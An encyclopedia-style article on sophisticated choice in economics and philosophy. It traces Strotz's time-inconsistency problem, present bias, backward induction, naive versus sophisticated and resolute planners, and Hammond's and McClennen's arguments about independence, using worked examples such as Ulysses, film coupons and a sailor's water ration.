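# Sophisticated choice: planning around one's own predicted future choices

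## Strotz's problem in 1956: a plan that one's later self will not follow

Sophisticated choice is a method of planning for agents who can foresee how their preferences will change before they finish carrying out their plans. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do at each later point, rules out every plan it would abandon partway, and chooses the best of the remaining plans. The method belongs to the theory of dynamic choice, which studies decisions spread over time and is part of economics and philosophy. It is usually contrasted with naive choice, which means starting on whichever plan looks best now without asking whether one will later follow it.

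The economist Robert Strotz (1955) set out the problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* and called his answer "consistent planning". The journal volume spans 1955 and 1956, and later writers mostly date the paper to 1956. They disagree about who introduced the word "sophisticated". Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits Peter Hammond in 1976, while Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits Robert Pollak in 1968. Strotz took his epigraph from the passage in the Odyssey where Ulysses tells his crew to bind him, and the story has remained the standard example.

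### Ulysses and his three plans

Ulysses must sail past the island of the Sirens, and he knows that their song will make him want to stay there forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) represents his situation as a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events in which each branch ends in an outcome. This tree has two choice points and no chance events. Before sailing, Ulysses can order the crew to tie him to the mast, in which case he returns home to Ithaca somewhat humiliated, with no further choice to make. Or he can sail unrestrained and choose again within earshot of the Sirens, where he either stays on the island or continues home with his dignity intact.

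| Plan | Outcome | His ranking before sailing | Would he carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail free, then continue home | Home, no humiliation | Best | No |
| Have the crew tie him to the mast | Home, some humiliation | Second | Yes |
| Sail free, then stay | Life on the island | Worst | Yes |

A naive Ulysses treats all three plans as open to him, picks the one he likes best, and sets off without ordering his crew to tie him to the mast. Sailing free gets him what he wants only if he later steers for home. But by then he will have heard the song and will prefer the island, so he won't steer for home even though he physically can. He carries out the first step of his favourite plan and ends up with the outcome he ranked last.

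A sophisticated Ulysses begins his reasoning at the island. He predicts that he would stay, crosses out the plan that has him continuing home, and compares what is left: the mast, or life with the Sirens. He chooses the mast. (The encyclopedia's version gives probability 1 to his staying. A Ulysses who thought he had some chance of resisting would have to treat sailing free as a gamble, and might take it.)

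Ulysses' mast is an example of precommitment, the use of an outside device to remove or penalise one's own later options. Sophisticated choice does not require such a device. Lotito retells an example of Hammond's in which the decision tree has the same shape. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict, but knows that once he has started he will not want to stop. A naive chooser starts taking the drug, while a sophisticated chooser avoids it without an outside device.

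This person also shows why two kinds of consistency need separate names. Preferences are time-consistent if a later self ranks the remaining options as the earlier self did. His are not, because addiction would reverse his ranking of stopping and carrying on. Dynamic consistency concerns conduct, and Lotito, following the philosopher Edward McClennen, takes it to mean carrying out the plan one adopted. The sophisticated chooser has this: he planned to abstain and he abstains. The naive chooser has neither kind. (McClennen himself went on to defend resolute choice, on which one might take the drug and then stop, because that was the plan.)

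### A fixed stock and a moving present

The passage of time alone can reverse a preference. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in *Doing It Now or Later*, in which someone has to do either seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. When asked on February 1, virtually everyone prefers the seven hours, but when asked on the morning of April 1, most people are apt to put the work off.

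A simple model of present bias reproduces this. The person counts what happens today in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β, here 0.8. In February both dates lie in the future, so the burdens weigh 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and the person prefers the earlier date. On April 1 the seven hours weigh 7 against the same 6.4, so the person prefers the later date. Any β below 7/8 produces this reversal, even though the person has learned nothing new and the work has not changed.

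Strotz posed the problem for a person with a fixed stock of something to consume between date 0 and date T, such as a man rationing fresh water on an ocean voyage. He left out risk altogether. Write C(t) for the rate of consumption at date t. Standing at date τ, the person values a whole path of consumption by

Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where u is the utility of consuming at date t and λ is the weight that utility gets, with λ(0) = 1. Everything turns on the fact that λ depends on the distance of t from the present. Strotz illustrates this with champagne on September 26. If he looks forward to it because that is his birthday, the attraction belongs in u and is as strong in January as in August. If he cares about it less because it is a long way off, the discount belongs in λ and will shrink as the day approaches. Economists had commonly run these together, which did no harm in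 theories where the present date never moves.

The best plan as seen from date 0 satisfies

λ(t) · u_C(t) = constant

for every t, where u_C is marginal utility, the gain from a little more consumption at that date. In words, discounted marginal utility must be equal at all dates. If it were higher on Friday than on Tuesday, the man could improve his plan by moving some water from Tuesday to Friday, and since each extra cup is worth less than the one before, he would go on moving it until the difference had gone.

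Suppose he now reconsiders at a later date τ, with whatever stock he has left. The same reasoning applies, except that the present has moved, so for the dates still to come he needs

λ(t − τ) · u_C(t) = constant.

The rest of the old plan meets this condition only if the ratio of λ(t) to λ(t − τ) is the same at every remaining date. For that to hold whenever he reconsiders, λ must fall at a constant proportional rate, which means λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the "harmony case". He explained that with such a function, 1957 has the same importance relative to 1958 whether one looks from 1956 or from 1957, so one would make the same decision in advance as on the day.

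For example, a sailor has 84 litres of water for three days, and his utility from each day's water is the logarithm of the amount he drinks, so the rule above makes each day's ration proportional to that day's weight. With present-biased weights of 1, ½ and ½, he plans on day one to drink 42, 21 and 21 litres. On day two he has 42 litres left, but the weights for the remaining days are now 1 and ½, so he wants to drink 28 and 14 litres instead of the equal rations he planned. With exponential weights of 1, ½ and ¼, he plans to drink 48, 24 and 12 litres. On day two he divides the remaining 36 litres into 24 and 12, as planned.

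Tyson adds that exponential discounting is uniquely consistent only among functions that depend purely on distance from the present. Weights attached to calendar dates can follow any pattern and still produce plans that one's later self will follow, provided the relative weights of any two dates never change. Outside these cases, there is no single best plan. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes "a plethora of temporary optimal policies", each best from one moment only.

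Strotz supposed that most of us overvalue the near future, but he had no experiments showing that people discount non-exponentially. He pointed instead to resolutions that always start next month, instalment plans with nothing due for two months, and the United States Army's offer to volunteers of a furlough starting the day they enlisted. Later psychological work on humans and other animals gives his supposition better support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), this work suggests that the discounted values of a small early reward and a larger late one often cross as the early reward comes near.

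### Precommitment and consistent planning

A person who never notices the conflict keeps making plans and dropping them. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift. A person who notices the conflict can respond in two ways.

A planner can precommit by making the later action irrevocable or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Strotz's examples include the request "Give me a good kick if I don't do such and such", insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs that pay poor returns, firms that manage money for actors, joining the army, and marrying in order to settle down. Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve instalments, though he could have taken it in nine and earned the interest. People should expect to regret such arrangements later, at least briefly, since otherwise the arrangements would have had no purpose.

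Some of these examples are weaker evidence of precommitment than Strotz wanted. He says that a worker who clears one oppressive debt and at once takes on another is commonly precommitting, but plain impatience would produce the same behaviour. Tyson has a similar doubt about modern retirement accounts. Far-sighted savers may use them to bind themselves, or paternalistic employers and governments may have designed them as incentives to steer people who are not far-sighted.

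Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which gives them a reason to keep their options open. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, built a quantitative model in which the perceived benefits of commitment are often smaller than the costs. Two things that influence this balance are how much the opportunity cost of a person's time varies, which is close to Strotz's point about opportunities, and the fact that people only partly foresee their own bias.

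Evidence from gyms considerably weakens the inference that people who buy commitments are sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin draw this inference because someone who expects to behave well tomorrow has no motive to restrict tomorrow's choices. But in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues found that about half of the people who took up contracts to go to the gym more also took up contracts to go less. Taking up a contract had little connection with measures of actual or perceived time inconsistency, and making people more aware of their inconsistency lowered demand for the contracts.

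When precommitment is unavailable or too burdensome, Strotz's other strategy is consistent planning. The person gives up the plan that looks ideal today and chooses "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". This is sophisticated choice, and Strotz's statement of the problem has lasted, though his mathematical solution has not.

He reasoned as follows. At any date τ the person really controls only a very short interval, from τ to τ + Δτ. Hold fixed what he consumed before it and what he will consume after it. The amount available within the interval is then fixed too, and all he can do is spread it over those few moments in the best way. As the interval shrinks towards zero, the only feature of λ that still matters is its slope at the present moment, λ′(0). Since this holds at every date, Strotz concluded that the consistent planner behaves like an exponential discounter with

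ln k = λ′(0).

One replaces the true discount function with the exponential curve that touches it at the present. Strotz thought parents and social pressure teach children to do roughly this, and he called the result thrift.

Replacing a discount function with the exponential that matches its slope at the present can drastically reduce the weight given to distant years. The function λ(s) = 1/(1 + 0.1s), with s in years, gives a weight of one quarter to a year three decades away. Its slope at the present is −0.1, so the matching exponential is e^(−0.1s), which gives that same year a weight of about one twentieth. The planner becomes consistent by applying his present impatience to every future year. Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, objects that this conflicts with Strotz's own complaint about myopia, and Strotz asked in his closing pages why the slope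 at the present should determine the value of k.

The more damaging criticism came from Pollak, who showed in 1968 that a planner who correctly predicts his later choices will not generally follow Strotz's path. Encarnacion reports that Strotz apparently accepted the point. Part of the trouble was that Strotz, as *Who Are I* (2021) observes, derived his plan without formally defining an equilibrium among a person's successive selves. He had noticed that the problem could instead be set up with the person choosing one period's consumption at a time, but he put this version in a footnote as apparently more complex and less fruitful.

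### An infinity of individuals

Economists of Strotz's time commonly judged arrangements by consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they prefer. Strotz argued that the principle has no meaning here, because the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals" with conflicting preferences. He compared them to a family of brothers living off an estate. Each year the eldest divides the income, and everyone knows that he will then die and the next brother will take over. Each brother gives his own weights to the others' interests. The one in charge can set up an irrevocable trust, or he can favour the brothers he loves best while he still has the power. An outsider who wants to respect "the family's" wishes has no obvious way to find out what they are.

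The same difficulty affects the verdict on Ulysses. Having himself tied to the mast is wise by the preferences he has before he sails, but disastrous by those he has near the island, where he will beg his crew to untie him. Some philosophers judge him by the whole voyage and fault him for arriving home humiliated when he could have sailed free and arrived proud. That criticism treats him as one agent who has mismanaged his own affairs. If he is many agents, the earlier one did as well as he could, given that he did not control the later one.

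Strotz's rule of thumb, adopted partly for practical reasons, was to trust a person to weigh two future dates against each other as long as neither was close. He thought the Mr. Smith of the 1950s was probably as good a judge as anybody between the Mr. Smith of 1960 and the Mr. Smith of 1970. Risk aside, he would have let the earlier Mr. Smith bind both later ones, provided the binding did not begin for a couple of years. He distrusted choices that bring immediate pleasure but leave the person worse off later. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise prefer a "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would wish now about her future behaviour. They rely on it sparingly, however, and present most of their comparisons as ones on which all of a person's selves would roughly agree. Both proposals give authority to a self with nothing immediate at stake, which is a reasonable way to pick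 a judge. But the self who wants the pleasure now has not agreed to it, and Strotz thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

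## From 1968: working backwards from predicted choices

Since Pollak corrected Strotz's mathematics in 1968, economists have solved the problem of consistent planning from the end. When the decision tree has finitely many choices, the procedure is as follows:

1. Go to each last decision point. Work out which option the chooser will prefer there, by the preferences he will have at that moment, and delete the others.
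2. Move back one decision point. Each option there now leads to a single predictable outcome, or to a known gamble if chance events follow. Work out which option he will prefer by the preferences he will have at this point, and delete the others.
3. Repeat until only the present decision remains, and make it.

This is backward induction. It also works for someone whose preferences never change, and leads him to the plan that looked best at the start. If his preferences do change, each step uses a different ranking, and he may end up with a plan he would not have picked freely at any date. A naive chooser instead works forwards and, as Collins explains in *Sophisticated present bias*, makes a new plan at each date.

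Game theorists use backward induction for games in which players move in turn, and the sophisticated chooser can treat his successive selves as such players. Each self moves once, has its own preferences, and does not control the others. A set of choices, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only his own choice. It is subgame-perfect if this also holds from every decision point onwards, including points that the players never reach. Backward induction guarantees subgame perfection because it selects the best option for the self at each point, given what later selves will do. The unreached points matter because they explain the choices people make. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because of what he would do if he were free near the island, a situation he never reaches.

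### A chore and a film

O'Donoghue and Rabin use two examples to show that foresight can help or harm. In the first, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. The report brings the same delayed reward whenever she writes it, so only the missed film matters. In the second, she has no report to write and has a coupon for just one of the four films. Her present bias β is ½ and she does not discount in any other way, so she gives anything after today half its full value.

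In each cell of the table, the first number is the weight of acting now, and the second is the weight of what she expects if she waits.

| Week | Film's worth | Chore, naive | Chore, sophisticated | Film, naive | Film, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 or 2.5: waits | 3 or 2.5: waits | 3 or 6.5: waits | 3 or 2.5: goes |
| 2 | 5 | 5 or 4: waits | 5 or 6.5: writes | 5 or 6.5: waits | 5 or 4: would go |
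| 3 | 8 | 8 or 6.5: waits | 8 or 6.5: would wait | 8 or 6.5: goes | 8 or 6.5: would go |
| 4 | 13 | Must write | Would have to write | Would go | Would go |

The naive person puts the report off three times, always expecting to write it the following Saturday, and misses the best film. The sophisticated person predicts that she would put it off again in week 3. If she waited in week 2, she would miss the film worth 13, so she writes the report that week. She puts it off in week 1 because she knows she will write it in week 2. A person without present bias would write it in week 1.

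With the coupon, the naive person waits for the last film until week 3, then gives in and sees a film worth 8. The sophisticated person knows that she would give in during week 3, so in week 2 she would choose a film worth 5 now over one worth 8 later. In week 1 she therefore chooses a film worth 3 now over one worth 5 later, and sees the worst of the four films.

Every one of her selves would have been better off if she had waited for the last film, counting only what still lies ahead of each. In week 1 she values the last film at 6.5 and the one she takes at 3. In later weeks she has nothing to look forward to because the coupon is gone. If she had kept it, she would have a film she values at 6.5 in weeks 2 and 3 and at 13 in week 4. But she can't rely on her week-3 self to wait, because that self would rather have 8 now. The naive person's outcome is not worse than waiting for every self,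 since her week-3 self prefers it.

A very mild bias can do as much damage. Suppose β is 0.9 and the films improve by 10 per cent a week for fifty weeks. After discounting, next week's film always counts for 0.99 times as much as the current one, so the sophisticated person goes in week 1. The naive person waits until week 49 and sees a film worth about 97 times as much as the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when rewards are immediate, even a tiny bias can severely harm a sophisticated person but does little harm to a naive one, and that the reverse is true when costs are immediate. They suspect that some uncertainty about a person's future self could slow the unravelling, but doubt that it would stop it altogether.

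The harm also depends on the person having only one thing to do. In another of their examples, the films in weeks 1, 2 and 3 are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one coupon, the sophisticated person goes in week 1 and the naive person in week 2. With two coupons that they must use, the naive person goes in weeks 1 and 2, for a total of 17. The sophisticated person skips week 1 because this commits her to going in weeks 2 and 3, for a total of 32.

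A problem like the coupon problem can arise even when there is no last self who can spoil the plan. Zhang (2023), in *Is a Sophisticated Agent Always a Wise One?*, constructs a problem in continuous time where there is no last decision before the end. In its only equilibrium, the agent does nothing and gains nothing. Another strategy yields a gain, judged at any moment before the end. Zhang argues that people in a prisoner's dilemma may fail to cooperate because they do not trust each other, but that a person has no reason to treat her future selves as opponents. However, at many moments she could do still better by departing briefly from the better strategy, so she needs some reason to expect that she won't.

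### What Strotz left out of the saver's problem

Pollak corrected Strotz's account of how much a saver passes on. Strotz had held fixed the stock left at the end of each instant. But that stock is the main thing the present self must decide, and the right amount depends on what later selves will do with it.

The difference can be large. With the discount function 1/(1 + 0.1s) again, a thirty-year plan and logarithmic utility, Strotz's planner, who uses the matching exponential, starts by consuming at a rate of about 10.5 per cent of the stock a year, while a planner who correctly predicts his later choices starts at about 7.2 per cent.

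A naive planner with logarithmic utility also begins at 7.2 per cent. Pollak found that naive and sophisticated savers with this utility function always behave alike, whatever their discount function. The sailor with 84 litres of water and weights of 1, ½ and ½ shows why. The naive sailor ends up drinking 42, 28 and 14 litres. The sophisticated sailor knows that his day-two self will take two thirds of what is left. But with logarithmic utility, passing on 1 per cent more water raises his utility on each later day by the same amount, however his later selves divide the water. His prediction therefore doesn't change how much he should pass on, and he also drinks 42, 28 and 14 litres.

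Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend this result to utility functions of the form

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ),

where a higher θ means a greater reluctance to let consumption vary over time, and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. Above 1, the sophisticated saver keeps a larger fraction of her wealth than the naive one. Below 1, she keeps a smaller fraction. If the sailor's θ is ½, he drinks 56 litres on day one when naive and about 58 when sophisticated. If it is 2, he drinks 34.8 when naive and 34.5 when sophisticated.

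The sailor knows that on day two he will leave too little water for day three. This makes saving less worthwhile, since he will drink too much of the saved water on day two, but it also gives him a reason to save extra so that he is not too short of water on day three. The second effect outweighs the first when he strongly dislikes uneven rations.

In Groneck and colleagues' model, whether a person saves more or less after learning of her own present bias depends only on θ, and the direction is the same for a person biased towards the future. A campaign to make savers aware of their inconsistency could therefore reduce saving. Groneck and colleagues explain that people who expect her to save more, as is natural, imagine her reacting against naive future selves, when her future selves will be sophisticated too. The result fails once the model includes risky wages or limits on borrowing, because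 the fraction of her wealth that tomorrow's self consumes then depends on how much she receives, which gives today's self a way to influence her.

### When the two kinds of chooser part ways

Naive and sophisticated people can act the same way even when their preferences reverse. Collins imagines a person choosing between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks, who can reconsider next week. With β at 0.95 and a further discount factor of 0.95 a week, the amounts are worth 90.25 and 94.31 today, but 100 and 99.28 next week. Both the naive and the sophisticated person take the $100, but only the sophisticated person expects to.

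Naive and sophisticated choosers behave differently only if there is another option that the person would take if she foresaw the reversal. Peter Hammond's 1976 analysis centred on this problem, which, Lotito reports, he called "essential inconsistency" and illustrated with the potential drug addict. The film example has the same pattern. In week 2 the person would most like to see the last film, then the current one, and least of all the week 3 film, which is the one she would see if she waited. According to Lotito, Hammond found that the naive and sophisticated approaches coincide only when there is no such inconsistency.

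The potential addict also shows why sophisticated choices may not fit any single ranking of outcomes. When he faces the full tree, he abstains. If the possibility of addiction is removed, so that he can only abstain or take the drug and stop, he takes the drug. Removing an option he did not choose has changed his choice, which could not happen if he were picking the highest item on one fixed list. His preferences on the first day are the same in both cases, but he would carry out the plan he ranks highest only in the second.

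Pollak's savers behave alike despite their conflicting preferences, but they can divide their stock in any way they like. Naive and sophisticated choosers can behave differently when their options are limited. Suppose the sailor must choose on day one between sealed daily rations of 30, 25 and 25 litres, and drinking 28 litres that day, then choosing on day two whether to split the remaining 56 litres into 28 and 28 or 42 and 14. The naive sailor plans to drink 28 litres each day but ends up drinking 28, 42 and 14. The sophisticated sailor foresees this and takes the sealed rations, even though they contain four litres less.

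When consumers can choose freely within a budget, a single utility function can sometimes describe their choices. The sailor's 42, 28 and 14 litres are what someone would drink if their weights on the three days were permanently 1, ⅔ and ⅓. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, show that this can also happen when utility is not logarithmic, and call such plans "effectively consistent". They add that traders in a market cannot make such a consumer poorer through a series of exchanges.

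The broader question of when this is possible goes back to Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*. They proved that naive planning is consistent only if the earlier self's preferences treat the future as a block, in effect ranking it as the later self will. Otherwise, they say, naive behaviour in hindsight "makes no sense from any point of view". They also found the conditions under which ordinary utility maximisation would produce the same behaviour as sophisticated choice.

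Hammond's condition also affects whether foresight does harm. In *A note on the welfare of a sophisticated time-inconsistent decision-maker*, Kodritsch proves that if a problem has a finite horizon, no ties and no essential inconsistency, a sophisticated person never ends up with an outcome that all her selves could improve on. The film example has a finite horizon and no ties, so its bad outcome depends on essential inconsistency in the addict's preferences.

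### Ties and missing solutions

Backward induction requires a prediction at every decision point, but it can't predict what an indifferent person will do, and the outcome can depend on that choice. Suppose the last film is worth 16 instead of 13. In week 3, going and waiting are then both worth 8 to her, so she is indifferent. If she would go, the earlier reasoning is unchanged and she sees the film worth 3 in week 1. If she would wait, then waiting is also best in weeks 1 and 2, and she sees the film worth 16.

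O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that an indifferent person acts at once, which guarantees a single solution. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, let the person choose at the outset the plan she likes best among those her later selves are willing to carry out. This rule selects waiting in the film example, and it seems to fit Strotz's advice better.

The tie-breaking rule matters more when options vary continuously. Say the last film is worth 13 again, and in week 0 the person can improve it by any amount, giving up one unit of enjoyment now for each unit of improvement. Each unit of improvement adds only half a unit of discounted enjoyment, so she wants only enough to make her week-3 self wait. If that self goes when indifferent, the film must be worth more than 16. There is no smallest number above 16, so she has no best choice. A rule that breaks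 ties in favour of her week-0 self solves this, because she can then raise the film's value to exactly 16.

With more periods, though, earlier selves may disagree about how to break the same tie. Gul and Pesendorfer show that the β model may have no well-defined solution when there are more than three periods and consumption can take any value in a range. Their condition is that, after any history, the person can find two nearly identical plans, one she would like to commit to and one she will end up following.

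They get around this with a model in which people can resist temptation at some loss of utility. It approximates Strotz's model so closely that no finite set of observed choices could distinguish the two. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) likewise find that adding a small amount of self-control removes the sudden jumps in behaviour and gives workable formulas for long horizons. So the problem comes from Strotz's strong assumption that a later self gives no weight to what earlier selves wanted, which is easy to relax slightly.

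### Inferring the planner from the choices

Tyson complains that sophistication became the standard assumption in economics largely because economists described it as standard. Whether the assumption holds for a particular person is an empirical question, but simple observation can mislead. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a sophisticated person writes a paper on Friday, although Saturday would be better, because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. An onlooker would see what looks like the opposite of a present bias.

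Some choices reveal time-inconsistent preferences even when no commitment device is available. Suppose a person can do a task on one of three days. Doing it on day one brings a later cost of 1 and no reward, on day two an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and on day three a reward of 1 at no cost. If β is ½, a sophisticated person does the task on day one, because she predicts that she would otherwise do it on day two. She takes a cost with no reward even though day three offered a reward at no cost, which no one with time-consistent preferences would do. O'Donoghue and Rabin give a similar example for naive people, who never pay for commitment, so tests that look for such payments miss them.

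Gul and Pesendorfer propose a test of sophistication based on how people rank sets of options before they have to choose from them. Suppose a person would rather be offered salad alone than salad or cake, and values the second offer no more than cake alone. This reveals that she expects to eat the cake. To test her expectation, an experimenter observes what she later chooses and removes the other options from the offer. A sophisticated person values the reduced offer as much as the original. A naive person values "salad or cake" as highly as salad alone because she expects to eat salad. If she then eats the cake and the experimenter removes the salad, she values the offer less, which shows that her expectation was wrong.

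A preference for fewer options doesn't prove that a person's selves disagree. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that someone might always think that she is better off without cake in the house, and that once it is there, eating it is better than the strain of resisting. She would make the same choices as a person with conflicting selves.

Le Yaouanq extends the comparison to people whose future tastes are partly random. In his framework, sophisticated people choose exactly the right commitments, while naive people underestimate how often they will deviate. Applying the framework in practice requires that people's demand for commitment reflect their beliefs. The gym members who signed contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less give reason to doubt that it does.

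Computer scientists face the same problem when they write programs to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes programs that use Bayesian inference to compare explanations of a person's choices, including naive and sophisticated planning. Suppose someone is walking to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A program that assumes consistent planning would tend to infer that she likes doughnuts best. A program that allows for naive planning can also consider the possibility that she intended to reach the café but gave in to temptation. If she instead takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, this suggests that she is a sophisticated planner who prefers the café but expects to give in if she passes the shop. In an experiment, human observers also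 explained choices by systematic departures from optimal planning.

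## From 1988: the case for keeping to the plan, and the replies

The potential addict and the film-goer abandon their plans because their preferences change over time. A person whose tastes stay the same can also abandon a plan if he ranks gambles in a way that conflicts with expected utility theory. Under that theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. From 1988, the debate about sophisticated choice turned increasingly to people who do not value gambles this way.

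### One choice in two lotteries

Someone holds one of 100 lottery tickets but hasn't seen its number. An official announces whether the number is 34 or lower. If it is, the ticket holder chooses between $2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, which pays nothing if he has ticket 1. If his number is above 34, he has no choice to make. He gets $2,400 in the first lottery and nothing in the second.

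| Lottery | Plan for a low number | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take the $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400.00 |
| First | Gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $2,168.10 |
| Second | Take the $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 | $734.40 |
| Second | Gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $0 | $742.50 |

These are two-stage versions of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. When people choose among the four gambles in a single step, they tend to prefer the sure $2,400 in the first lottery and the $2,500 gamble in the second. The last column uses a rule that produces this pattern. He counts the least he could receive in full, then adds 90 per cent of the average amount above it.

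Expected utility theory rules the pattern out. Within each lottery, tickets 35–100 contribute the same amount to both plans, so they cancel out, and the remaining comparison is the same in both lotteries. The pattern also violates the independence axiom, under which a preference between two gambles should not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

Once he knows that his number is low, he faces the same choice in both lotteries. By his rule the gamble is now worth about $2,184, so if he decides afresh he takes the $2,400. He had planned to do that in the first lottery, but in the second he had planned to gamble. Someone who would rather gamble at this point breaks his plan in the first lottery instead. Each of them breaks a plan that had already allowed for what the official told him.

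Howard Raiffa gave an early version of this argument in 1968, which Lotito retells. In the example, you will draw a ball from an urn at nine o'clock. If it is white, you will choose between a sure prize and a gamble. Would your choice depend on what an orange ball would have paid? Would you announce a different choice at 8.55 from the one you would make at 9.05? Anyone who answers no to both questions can't also have the common Allais preferences.

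In the second lottery, the naive chooser plans to gamble but takes the $2,400 if his number is low. The sophisticated chooser predicts that he would do the same, so he values the lottery at $734.40. He would pay up to $8.10 in advance for a device that made him gamble. He would pay the same amount to choose before the official speaks, and so avoid free information. The resolute chooser plans to gamble and does so without paying for either.

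### Hammond's theorem

Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a person who cares only about consequences must satisfy the independence axiom. His theorem rests on three main assumptions:

1. The person has some way of choosing in every finite decision tree.
2. At each point he chooses as he would if the tree began there.
3. The results he chooses depend only on which results the tree makes available, whatever the order of choices and chance events.

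His choices therefore reflect a single consistent ranking of gambles that satisfies independence. If his preferences are also continuous, meaning that they do not jump suddenly when probabilities change slightly, he must maximise expected utility.

The lottery shows how the proof works. The third assumption requires that he get the same gamble whether he chooses before or after the official speaks. The second requires that he choose afterwards as he would if he had never held a ticket and were offered the $2,400 or the gamble. That choice is the same in both lotteries, so his choice beforehand must also be the same in both.

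Experiments had already shown that people often violate expected utility theory, and economists were developing other theories to fit their behaviour. Hammond's result suggested that these theories might describe well how people choose, but not how they should choose. His assumptions seemed to require little more than attention to consequences, and people who violated independence could end up with plans that were worse by their own standards. According to Lotito, Mark Machina, who worked on the rival theories, called this kind of argument one of the most "formidable" against them.

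### Giving up separability

In 1989, Machina replied by rejecting the second assumption, a form of separability, which is the condition that choice at a point in a tree depends only on what can still happen from there. Machina thought that someone who had cared about a risk before the draw could reasonably keep taking it into account afterwards. As Lotito quotes him, such a risk is gone in the sense of "consumed", rather than "gone in the sense of irrelevant".

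He illustrated this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. His mother can reply that he has had his chance.

In the second lottery, Machina's chooser still counts the 66 worthless tickets after learning that his ticket is not one of them. So he compares $742.50 with $734.40, as he did at the start, and gambles.

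Edward McClennen reached a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He divided Hammond's argument into four conditions, which Lotito sets out. Simple reduction requires a person to rank a plan that takes only one choice, made at the start, as he ranks the gamble it gives him. Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence requires that it make no difference whether he carries out a plan by one choice at the start or by several along the way. The other two conditions are dynamic consistency and separability.

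| Condition | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
| Dynamic consistency | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Separability | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

McClennen showed that the four conditions together imply independence, so anyone with the Allais preferences must give up at least one of them. The sophisticated chooser will gamble in the second lottery if he can commit in advance, but not if he has to choose after the announcement. The resolute chooser gambles in both cases, but would take the $2,400 if he were offered the same choice outside the lottery.

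### Can the successive selves cooperate?

McClennen defended resolute choice on practical grounds. He thought a person could reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray, 2013, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). The arrangement is supposed to benefit all of these selves, as waiting for the last film would have done.

Jaffray gives a case where it does. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The person dislikes betting at unknown odds. Someone will toss a coin and then draw a ball. Taking $1 as the small bonus in Jaffray's example, she has two options:

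- She can accept $1 now, plus $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow.
- She can wait for the toss and then choose between two bets. One pays $100 on red. The other pays $2 for certain, plus $100 on black after heads or on yellow after tails.

Before the toss, the bet on black or yellow has a known one in three chance of winning, because the coin is equally likely to select either colour. After the toss, the bet depends on one colour whose odds she does not know, so she would switch to red. A sophisticated chooser predicts the switch and accepts the first option, which offers the same chance of $100 as red, plus an extra dollar. But if she waited and refused to switch, she would get a dollar more than the first option gives, whatever the results of the toss and the draw. Her later self would gain too, since she would hold the same bet with $2 instead of $1.

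Cooperation is harder to justify in McClennen's own example, which adds a third option to the second lottery. Before the announcement, the ticket holder can exchange his ticket for one that pays $2,401 if his number is low and $1 if it is high. By the rule in the table, the new ticket is worth $735.40. The sophisticated chooser makes the exchange because he expects that he would otherwise take the $2,400. The resolute chooser keeps his ticket and gambles, which is the better plan as judged from the start. If his number is low, however, his later self, judging afresh, is worse off under that plan, because he values the gamble at about $2,184, less than the $2,401 he would have had from the exchange.

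Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate at all, since game theory already offers sophisticated choice as the solution for selves who don't. He answers that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He also considers weaker forms of cooperation. In one, each self agrees only to avoid any move that belongs solely to dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some other strategy beats whatever happens. This stops the person from paying to avoid information, but her moves can still form a dominated strategy when taken together.

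Without backward induction, a fully resolute chooser may also have to compare every complete plan at the outset. Jaffray warns that this much computation may be impractical even in medium-sized problems.
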